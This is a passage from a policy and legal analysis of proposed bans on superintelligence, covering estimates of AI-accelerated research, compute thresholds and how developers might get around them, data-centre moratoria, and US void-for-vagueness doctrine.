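With the same compute for experiments, researchers would need about seven times as much labour to make discoveries 2.7 times as fast (2.7² ≈ 7.3). Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new one takes more work.

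Someone enforcing a ban on AI that can "greatly accelerate" research could therefore have to look for a twofold, threefold or tenfold increase, depending on whether the law measures models, algorithms or researchers. The tenfold increase for researchers would be the easiest to exceed and the hardest to prove. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but that METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

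Records of computer code are more objective but also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must still have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him. If an AI writes 800 lines where a person would have written 100, the amount of code increases eightfold, but the program may be worse.

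Anthropic has also tried to measure who directs the work. On an index it published in September 2026, Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August, still under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. "Leading" a project can mean choosing its goal or only organising the steps after a person has chosen it, and a law would have to distinguish between the two meanings.

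AI still seems much worse at some parts of research than at others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, reports that models continued to improve quickly at tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

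In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters have relied too much on tidy benchmarks. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI does much worse on real research. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than forecasts predicted. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, so he can't show that METR's estimate is wrong. His findings and METR's could both be true, because AI might do most of a company's programming and still be poor at deciding what to program.

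That would leave people involved in the research. METR's interviewees said that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. If judgement remains the bottleneck, a ban on fully autonomous research might restrict companies little today and stop them later, when it mattered. But it wouldn't stop people and AI from building a dangerous system together.

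### A step or a slope

A sudden jump in capability would give a legislature an obvious place to draw a line, if it could predict the jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. He thinks the internal models rule this out, because they continue along a steeper line. In a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. With so few models, it is hard to choose between these descriptions.

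In either case, progress after Mythos looks continuous. A law can still set a useful threshold on a continuous scale, as a speed limit does, but somebody has to choose the number and measure it. Anthropic's safety policy provides a test of how well this works. According to Cotra's summary, the company reaches its threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by then.

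In August, Anthropic said publicly that it hadn't reached a twofold speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which was less certain. According to Mowshowitz, the September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, so it did not claim a doubling either. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two more documents from November, one about a new model and one for prospective investors.

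| Date in 2026 | Source | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of that report | Central estimate just below 2 |
| September | Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though that is uncertain |
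| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for investors | Threshold met, based on expected future models |

The last two assessments are consistent, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction. But a criminal law that used this threshold would have to specify which of them counts, and who bears the burden of proof when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and the legal limit is 2. The company's lawyers and the prosecutor would also disagree about which analysis to use, because one gives 1.1, which is below the limit, and another gives 2.9, which is above it.

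Such a threshold may also come too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR needed 11 weeks for its larger assessment. At twice the old pace, a company makes about five months' worth of progress in that time. If faster progress produces better research assistants, which speed up progress further, the next 11 weeks could bring even more. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, but was not confident that it understood the possible bottlenecks well enough.

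A legislature could regulate how companies use their models instead of measuring the speed-up. In an essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. He wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work, and decides for itself what counts as such work. An official enforcing this exemption would again have to sort research projects.

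The waiting period is much easier to define, because it starts when training ends. It could also have a considerable effect. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If Anthropic had to wait 90 days with each, it would often finish the next model before it could use the last one for capability research. A legislature that distrusted the exemption could remove it and prohibit all AI research with a new model during the waiting period. That would simplify the rule but deprive safety researchers of the best available tool.

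### Three premises, unevenly supported

The first of the inseparability argument's three premises has the most support. Frontier models have improved at many things together, and Anthropic uses its general models to develop their successors. If companies continue this way, superintelligence would most likely come from improving general AI. The premise allows that narrow AI can be extremely useful, so AlphaFold is not a counterexample. But the studies can't rule out a route to superintelligence that nobody has tried.

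The second premise, that no feature marks a project as superintelligence research until the results are in, is more doubtful. These studies would not help an official decide whether a faster attention method is dangerous. But an inspector inside a company could see that a new general model was designing experiments for the next one, and could recognise this as riskier than using the model to answer customers' questions, even though it doesn't prove that superintelligence will follow.

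The evidence can't settle the third premise, which depends on how much progress in general AI people should give up for safety. But the evidence suggests that it would be difficult to let general models keep improving rapidly at medicine while preventing them from improving at anything dangerous. A pause in using new models for AI research looks more feasible, though it would also slow the development of better medical models. If METR is right that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, a company could speed up its progress considerably without exceeding the compute growth a legislature had expected.

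## Whether computing power can stand in for the prohibited work

Lawmakers who need a numerical threshold still usually choose training compute, mostly because a developer can tell from its own plans whether a run will cross the threshold before it starts. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests adding a compute threshold to proposals that otherwise refer only to "advanced systems". It notes that courts and regulators might treat compute as a rough guide to risk even where no statute mentions it.

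### Counting the operations

The six operations per parameter per token in the usual estimate come from two passes through the network. First the computer multiplies each parameter by a number that depends on the text and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the total is therefore

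C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

An inspector can check this figure from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of full speed, Meta's model would occupy 10,000 A100s for about 50 weeks. A developer that rented that many chips for that long couldn't plausibly claim to have used only 10^24 operations. The company that rented out the chips could report the total without seeing the model.

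Heim and Koessler make the strongest case for using training compute. They argue that it tends to rise with a model's abilities and risks, that developers can estimate it before training and measure it cheaply, and that outsiders can verify it. A developer using a given method can't reduce it without making the model weaker. Training compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small developers. In 2024 they estimated that the computation would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming cheap rental and excluding staff and experiments.

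*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would build limits into the hardware. It proposes caps on operations, licences that chips need to run, fixed arrangements of chips and a global registry. Authorities could then prevent an illegal run instead of punishing the developer afterwards.

### The limits in use

| Rule | Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks |
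| Sanders–Casar pause | 10^25, reportedly | Development stops until a federal review process is running |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Developer must join the federal testing programme |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 | Developer has safety and reporting duties |

The figure for the Sanders–Casar pause comes from Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Sanders and Casar's summary mentions only "advanced AI". If Landes is right, the bill would stop companies from repeating a training run that Meta finished in 2024. It would still allow most specialised biology models, which Heim and Koessler say need about a hundredth as much compute as general ones. That suits Casar's hope for medical breakthroughs, but the compute limit also wouldn't stop a small model that designs toxins.

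In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported more than 10^25 operations, and perhaps a handful of others. No developer had officially reported more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028, including 81 that will have passed 10^26. Under a reporting rule, that growth would mean more reports for officials to review, while a ban at 10^25 would prevent many of those models from being built.

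### How long a fixed ceiling holds

A fixed limit on computing power gets weaker as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites, a training run of 10^25 operations can achieve after three years what once took 27 times as many. The table shows how strongly this effect depends on the yearly rate.

| Yearly efficiency gain | What a 10^25 run equals after three years | Limit needed to hold ability constant |
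|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 9.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 10^28 | 10^22 |

A ceiling can still delay developers. Suppose the best models use 10^27 operations when a government limits new ones to 10^25. If efficiency triples each year, developers need about 4.2 years to make up the lost factor of 100 (ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2). If it grows sixfold each year, they need about 2.6 years.

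After that, progress continues but more slowly. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for leading models grew about fourfold a year. Efficiency also improved threefold a year, so the combined effect was equivalent to a twelvefold annual increase in compute. Under the ceiling only the threefold gain remains, so an advance that used to take one year takes about 2.3 years (ln 12 / ln 3 ≈ 2.3). A fixed ceiling on training compute therefore halts progress for a few years and then slows it, if methods keep improving at the old rate.

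The halt will last only if someone keeps lowering the limit. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. In the U.S. Senate, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*) would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. If Congress took two years, a lawful run could do nine times as much by then. The bill's testing programme would expire after seven years, by which time a run of 10^26 operations could achieve what would have taken 2.2 × 10^29 at the start.

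Lowering the limit also increases the number of people who could break it. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 operations costs about $260,000. They cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so three years later the same run would cost less than $100,000. With sixfold efficiency gains, the regulator would have to control runs costing about $12,000. Many university departments could afford that, so thousands of people could break a limit meant for a few technology companies.

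### Disputed rates of progress

Researchers do not agree on how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. For language models, the widely used figure of roughly threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute and found yearly reductions of between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. It calls this method quite unreliable because there were few models to compare.

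Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the rate at about 2.1 and question whether a single rate makes sense. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improvements with older methods, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed at that scale by less than a factor of ten, whereas the earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023 was a factor of 22,000.

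They attribute most of the difference to scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 350. The switch and a better balance between model size and training text together account for 88 per cent of the gains they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

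If this is right, a ceiling would last longer than the table suggests, because some improvements help only in runs above the ceiling. Researchers might not even notice them, since a method that excels at large scale can look mediocre in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow the improvement of algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than 29 million parameters, and their extrapolation stops at 1.3 × 10^22 operations. A ceiling of 10^25 operations is nearly 800 times higher, so developers could keep all the gains they describe and would miss only those that need runs above the ceiling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also considered gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible.

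*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large models and expresses an extreme version of this as

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is stuck at 10 and A is already 100, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, so even an AI that was brilliant at inventing algorithms couldn't get around the ceiling.

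The paper adds that researchers may have developed methods for large models because they expected ever more compute. Under a ceiling on compute, they would have a reason to look for methods that need less. When a government taxes cars by engine size, manufacturers learn to get more power out of small engines. The historical data come from a period without a ceiling, so a legislature can't use them to estimate how large this effect would be.

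### What the count leaves out

A developer can also make a model more capable without a larger pre-training run. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because later training usually took about 1 per cent as much computation and, except in one small robotics model, at most about 14 per cent. Their recommendation was reasonable in 2024 but is much less so now. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, improved capability as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. By 2026 OpenAI was planning reinforcement learning runs important enough to put on hold.

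The EU AI Act's recitals say that the compute total should include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A company that spends 9 × 10^24 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning would then cross the 10^25 threshold, which it wouldn't if only pre-training counted. Counting all of this compute closes that larger gap, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, so someone could teach a lawful model a dangerous skill without noticeably changing the total.

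Computation done while a model is in use doesn't count as training. Suppose a model writes a working program one time in ten, and a test can tell whether a program works. If the model makes 20 independent attempts, it has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, cites an estimate that improvements after training can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. She adds that users can give some models whole books along with a question, and that this material could include sensitive biological data.

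Aguirre would limit the computing power used to run a system as well as to train it. But a popular chatbot uses an enormous amount in total while answering millions of simple questions, so the limit would have to apply to each task or each system. An agent could get around a per-task limit by splitting one task into a thousand.

Distillation is another way around a compute limit. A developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which can become nearly as capable with far less compute. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that this might not help a developer in Europe, because the EU AI Act also lets officials classify a model by its performance on benchmarks. For a moratorium, the main problem is existing models. If a government bans new training runs above 10^25 operations but lets companies keep models that used 10^26, companies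 can go on using those models to train small ones. The small models may not surpass the large ones by much, but distillation can spread the same abilities to anyone with a small cluster.

Hooker also asks how to count the computing power of combined models. Five models trained with 9 × 10^24 operations each are below the EU's threshold, but a system that passes work between them uses models that took 4.5 × 10^25 operations in total to train. Counting the total may also cover a small firm whose software sends questions to three other companies' models, while counting each model separately would let a developer build a large system out of lawful parts.

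Training can be split across locations too. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that proposals to make data centres identify their customers also depend on compute thresholds. A vetoed California bill, for example, would have required checks when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. A developer that spread a training run across ten data centres might stay below the limit at each. The operators would notice only if they shared records, which is one argument for a registry.

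### A filter or a boundary

Hooker calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She writes that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set a lower limit of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences. One model exceeded that limit sixfold without seeming more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could have avoided the limit by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

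Her best-known evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the formula Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Falcon was also older. The comparison is good evidence that a fixed limit goes out of date, but weaker evidence that compute is useless to a regulator for judging models of the same age. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute.

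Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. Training compute is only a rough guide to how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to its abilities, which are only a rough guide to the harm it will do. They therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" and want to use it only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would be examined more closely, and the results would determine what their developers had to do. The EU AI Act works somewhat like this, because the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

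A moratorium would use the same number to decide which work is illegal. The strongest defence of compute thresholds doesn't support this, since Heim and Koessler say that compute alone generally shouldn't determine what safety measures a developer must take. They make exceptions for precautions that officials can lift once a model is shown to be harmless, and for stricter rules if the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. Those exceptions wouldn't cover a permanent ban at 10^25 FLOP, though they might cover a temporary pause at the frontier followed by a review of each model.

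Developments since 2024 partly support both positions. Heim and Koessler expected improvements after training to be gradual and unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Reasoning models make that expectation look too confident, and they seem to support Hooker's warning about computation outside pre-training. But the companies that worry lawmakers still rely on huge clusters, so a compute threshold remains a good way to find them, even though it has become a worse measure of what their models can do.

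Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several kinds of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI company where Hooker headed a research lab, also recommends thresholds that adjust, as well as clearer rules for counting compute. Heim and Koessler mention a version that would always set the limit at a tenth of the largest model's compute.

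Limits set relative to other models suit a testing programme better than a moratorium. If the limit is a tenth of the computing power used to train the largest model, it rises from 10^26 to 10^27 operations when somebody trains a model with 10^28 operations instead of 10^27, so the rule wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing. A percentile limit would also rise with the frontier, and if every company stopped training large models, the top 5 per cent of small ones would still be over it. A moratorium needs a limit that falls as methods improve, but researchers don't agree on how fast that happens, so officials would have to estimate the rate.

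### Regulating large developers

Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. The Kill Switch Act partly does this with its revenue test, and California reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Heim and Koessler describe a similar approach in the EU's law on online platforms, which places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users.

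A rule of this kind covers everything a company does, so it applies whether a new ability came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or distillation, and nobody has to decide which of five cooperating models to count. The threshold also still works when algorithms improve, because a company with $10 billion in revenue is still large after its training runs become ten times as efficient.

However, revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, hire a hundred excellent researchers and build a superintelligence before it sold anything. A legislature could also count spending on AI research, but spending limits, like compute limits, weaken over time. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every 2.1 years and methods improve threefold each year, what a fixed budget can achieve rises about 4.2-fold a year, compared with threefold for a fixed number of operations.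 A company might also split into smaller ones, so the law would have to treat firms under common control as one.

The bigger difficulty for a moratorium is that a company's size doesn't determine which work it must stop. Google trains frontier models, but it also uses AI to filter spam and translate text. Halting all of its AI work would be absurd, so the law would still have to define the dangerous work. Size is more useful for deciding where to send inspectors, who could then examine how a company uses its models internally. It could also determine which companies have to observe a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes.

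### Halting data centres

In March 2026, six months before he proposed banning superintelligence, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would ban building or upgrading AI data centres instead of banning research. The bill defines an AI data centre as a site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", or one that has more than 20 megawatts of capacity and either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack.

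Officials could enforce this without understanding AI, by measuring the power supply and looking for cooling pipes. A building site is also much harder to hide than an algorithm, and the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. But the second half of the definition doesn't mention AI, so it would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer that only forecasts the weather. The first half has no minimum size and leaves "at scale" undefined.

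The bill wouldn't stop anyone from training models in existing data centres. If each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 20-megawatt site can hold about 14,000. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for a small cluster, the site could perform about 4.4 × 10^26 operations in a year, 44 times the EU's threshold. Companies with much larger sites could continue frontier training and benefit from improvements in algorithms. They could also switch chips from serving customers to training. The ban on upgrades would matter more over time, because these companies couldn't install faster chips.

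The bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires of Congress, if the hardware is for AI data centres or for training or running AI at scale. Since Congress hasn't passed those laws, few countries are likely to have comparable ones. The ban would initially cover most of the world and slow frontier developers abroad, at least until they found other suppliers.

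Construction could resume only after Congress had expressly ended the moratorium and passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses, share AI companies' wealth with the public, and ensure that new data centres don't raise electricity bills. Builders would have to wait for all of these laws even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe.

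Those other aims may make a construction halt easier to pass than a limit on training. Landes reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in the November 2026 midterms and passed about 33 restrictive ones, mostly because of utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Someone who votes against a data centre because of the noise doesn't need an opinion about superintelligence, and may drop the objection if the owner installs quieter fans.

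## Whether a vague prohibition can be valid law

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a person could go to prison for up to 20 years if a jury decided that an AI exceeds human cognitive performance. No instrument can measure this, although an inspector can read a data centre's power supply off a meter. Whether a legislature may punish people under such a rule is partly a question about vague words in general, which philosophers have debated since ancient Greece.

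### Heaps and vehicles

The oldest puzzle about vagueness concerns a heap of sand. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never makes it a heap. If both premises are true, a million grains are not a heap either, which is false. By the same reasoning, no amount of training could produce a superintelligence, because OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was not superintelligent and one more training step never turns a model that isn't superintelligent into one that is.

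Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Timothy Williamson holds that some exact number of grains makes a heap, although nobody can find out which. Others hold that in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that the grains form a heap. On both views there are heaps, so an unclear boundary doesn't by itself show that a superintelligence ban has no content. But neither view helps a developer who needs to know where to stop, because the exact boundary either can't be found or doesn't exist.

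The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described how judges apply vague rules, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes cars, and a margin of disputed cases, such as roller skates and toy cars. A judge can simply apply the rule to cases in the core, but has to make a choice about those in the margin, often by asking what the rule is for.

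A ban on superintelligence also has a core of clear cases. A machine that designed better drugs than any chemist, out-negotiated every diplomat and could seize control of a country would count as superintelligent on anyone's reading. But no clear case exists yet. A park-keeper enforcing a ban on vehicles can point to cars in the street, whereas every AI a court could examine today is either a marginal case or outside the category. If the ban works, no court will ever see a clear case, and every serious prosecution will involve a marginal one.

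Timothy Endicott argues in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that legislators can't remove vagueness from the law and shouldn't always want to. Exact rules can produce arbitrary results. If it were illegal to leave a child under 12 alone, a mother who left a sensible 11-year-old for ten minutes would be guilty, but a father who left a 12-year-old for two weeks would not. A law against neglect is vaguer but would treat both parents more fairly. Exact rules also depend on vaguer ones. A limit of 10^25 operations is exact only once somebody has decided which operations count as training.

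Vagueness matters more in a criminal law than in a contract, where a vague word may only cost one side some money. A researcher who guesses wrong about what a vague criminal law prohibits may go to prison for 20 years. Researchers will therefore avoid work that comes close to what is prohibited. Some supporters of a moratorium would welcome this caution, but it would also stop work that the legislature had decided to allow.

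The LessWrong post *what could a policy banning agi look like* asks whether a fuzzy definition is a problem, since the legal system uses them all the time. A lawyer's reply on the same forum, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), argues that it is, because society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter but might not survive a similar mistake about AGI. The lawyer expects companies to treat a fuzzy ban as multinationals treat tax law, keeping to the letter while avoiding perhaps 80 per cent of its effect. The reply therefore asks for precise limits on particular abilities, such as an AI copying itself without help, and for liability regardless of intent.

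The tax example partly supports the opposite conclusion. Tax codes are among the most precise laws, and avoidance depends on that precision because an adviser can design a transaction that falls just outside a definition. In 2013 Britain added a deliberately open-ended rule against abusive tax arrangements to catch schemes the exact rules had missed. Similarly, a company that knew the exact test score at which its model became illegal could train the model to score one point less.

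### When American courts strike down a criminal law

In the United States, a criminal law can be void for vagueness. The Washington Legal Foundation's *The Supreme Court's Johnson v. United States Ruling* (2015) quotes the test, which a law fails if it does not give "ordinary people fair notice of the conduct it punishes" or has so few standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

The Supreme Court explained the reasons for the test in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had demonstrated outside an Illinois high school and was convicted under a city ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Court said that vague laws trap innocent people, let police officers and juries set policy, and frighten people out of lawful speech. But it upheld the ordinance, adding that we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language.

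The phrase "tends to disturb" might have troubled the justices on its own, but they accepted it because they expected the Illinois courts to apply it only to noise that had disrupted classes or was about to. The ordinance also applied only at a fixed place and time, and only to people who acted wilfully. A superintelligence ban could survive in the same way if a court could find a narrower meaning that fits the ban's purpose.

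In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court could find no such meaning. A federal law raised the sentence for a felon caught with a gun from at most ten years to at least 15 if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The law counted burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies, along with any other crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors argued that Samuel Johnson's earlier possession of a short-barrelled shotgun was such a crime.

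Judges applying this clause had to imagine the ordinary case of the crime and estimate how dangerous that was, regardless of what the defendant had actually done. As the National Association for Public Defense recounts, the Court found "grave uncertainty" about how to estimate the risk, and further uncertainty about how much risk was enough for the clause to apply. The Court had already tried to apply the clause in several cases, ruling in one that it did not cover drunk driving, and its failure to find a consistent principle counted against the clause.

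In the same decision, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that a clause is valid merely because some crimes clearly fall within it. It cited a 1921 decision that struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" prices, even though the ban would plainly have covered a grocer who charged $1,000 for a pound of sugar. The clear cases that Hart called the core can therefore show that a prohibition means something without making it valid criminal law. But the Court said it was not casting doubt on the many laws that mention a "substantial risk", because those generally require a jury to judge how risky one person's conduct was on one occasion.

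### The drug that is almost on the list

A chemist can alter one part of a banned molecule and sell a drug that is not on the U.S. government's list. Congress responded in 1986 with the Analogue Act. It covers drugs whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a seriously restricted drug, if their effect is also substantially similar, or the seller claims or intends it to be. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), courts must treat such a drug like one in the most restricted class if the seller intends people to consume it.

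Stephen McFadden sold stimulants labelled as bath salts and said he hadn't known that the law covered them. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that he knew. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015) describes two ways they could do so. They could show that he knew the drug was controlled, even if he couldn't name it, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the law. The trial judge had asked the jury only whether he knowingly distributed a mixture with an effect substantially similar to that of a controlled drug, according to extracts published by the Indiana Courts (2015). The Court sent the case back.

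McFadden also argued that the Act would be too vague without a stricter knowledge requirement. The Court replied that the requirement it had just described already reduced that danger, because it narrows the law and limits what prosecutors can do. The law does not trap an innocent person when it punishes a seller who knows what makes the drug an analogue.

Sanders and Casar's published summary of their bill similarly covered AI that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. American courts can apply a phrase like this. Federal law counts a broken machine gun as a machine gun if somebody can "readily" restore it, and in 1973 an appeals court applied the rule to a gun that needed about eight hours' work in a machine shop. A jury could likewise consider how many hours, how many chips and how much skill a modification would take.

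The comparison with drugs is weaker when experts have to judge resemblance. A chemist can draw a new molecule next to the banned one, but no superintelligence exists to set beside a frontier model, so experts would have to compare the model with their idea of one.

A knowledge requirement also helps only if the facts settle whether the law applies. A developer might know all of its model's test scores and still not know whether the model "exceeds human cognitive performance", because it is unclear what that phrase means. The Sanders–Casar bill requires only recklessness. But Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals unaffiliated with a company, so a junior engineer at a company probably wouldn't face prison.

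### "Exceeds" and "could lead to"

The sponsors' definition, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", but doesn't specify which humans or which domains. A court could settle which humans by looking at the law's purpose, as the justices did in *Grayned*. The sponsors fear AI that people can't control, so "human" would more sensibly mean the leading experts than the median adult. A court would find it harder to supply a list of domains without rewriting the statute.

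Still, this phrase applies to a system that exists. A jury would hear what the model had done in tests and decide whether that was better than what people do, much as juries already decide whether a particular driver was reckless. *Johnson* does not invalidate most laws of that kind. A court that was willing to interpret "human" and "most" would probably uphold the definition, at least against a developer whose model beat the experts at nearly everything.

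The definition of a precursor, which Reason quotes as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. It sets no minimum probability and gives no way to estimate one, and the Supreme Court struck down the clause in *Johnson* because of the same two uncertainties. Judges applying that clause could at least consult real burglaries, while a jury in an AI case would have to imagine a series of future inventions, with the help of experts who might disagree as much as Ball and Tegmark.

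The recklessness standard would add a second risk to assess. Suppose an executive thinks a model has a 10 per cent chance of developing some trait, and that the trait has a 5 per cent chance of leading to superintelligence. The combined chance is 0.5 per cent (0.10 × 0.05). It isn't obvious whether the jury should consider the executive to have ignored a 10 per cent risk or a 0.5 per cent risk.

Prosecutors would have two good replies. First, in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), which struck down a similar clause in an immigration case, the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that the problem was the combination of an imagined ordinary case with an ill-defined amount of risk. The AI bill has the ill-defined risk, but a jury would apply it to a real model. Second, if a court treated the six listed traits as the only precursors, the jury would only have to decide what the model does now, for instance whether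 it can automate AI research. "Greatly accelerate" would remain vague, but only in the same way as "substantial". The sponsors could remove most of the constitutional risk by deleting the general phrase and keeping the list.

### Legal certainty in Europe

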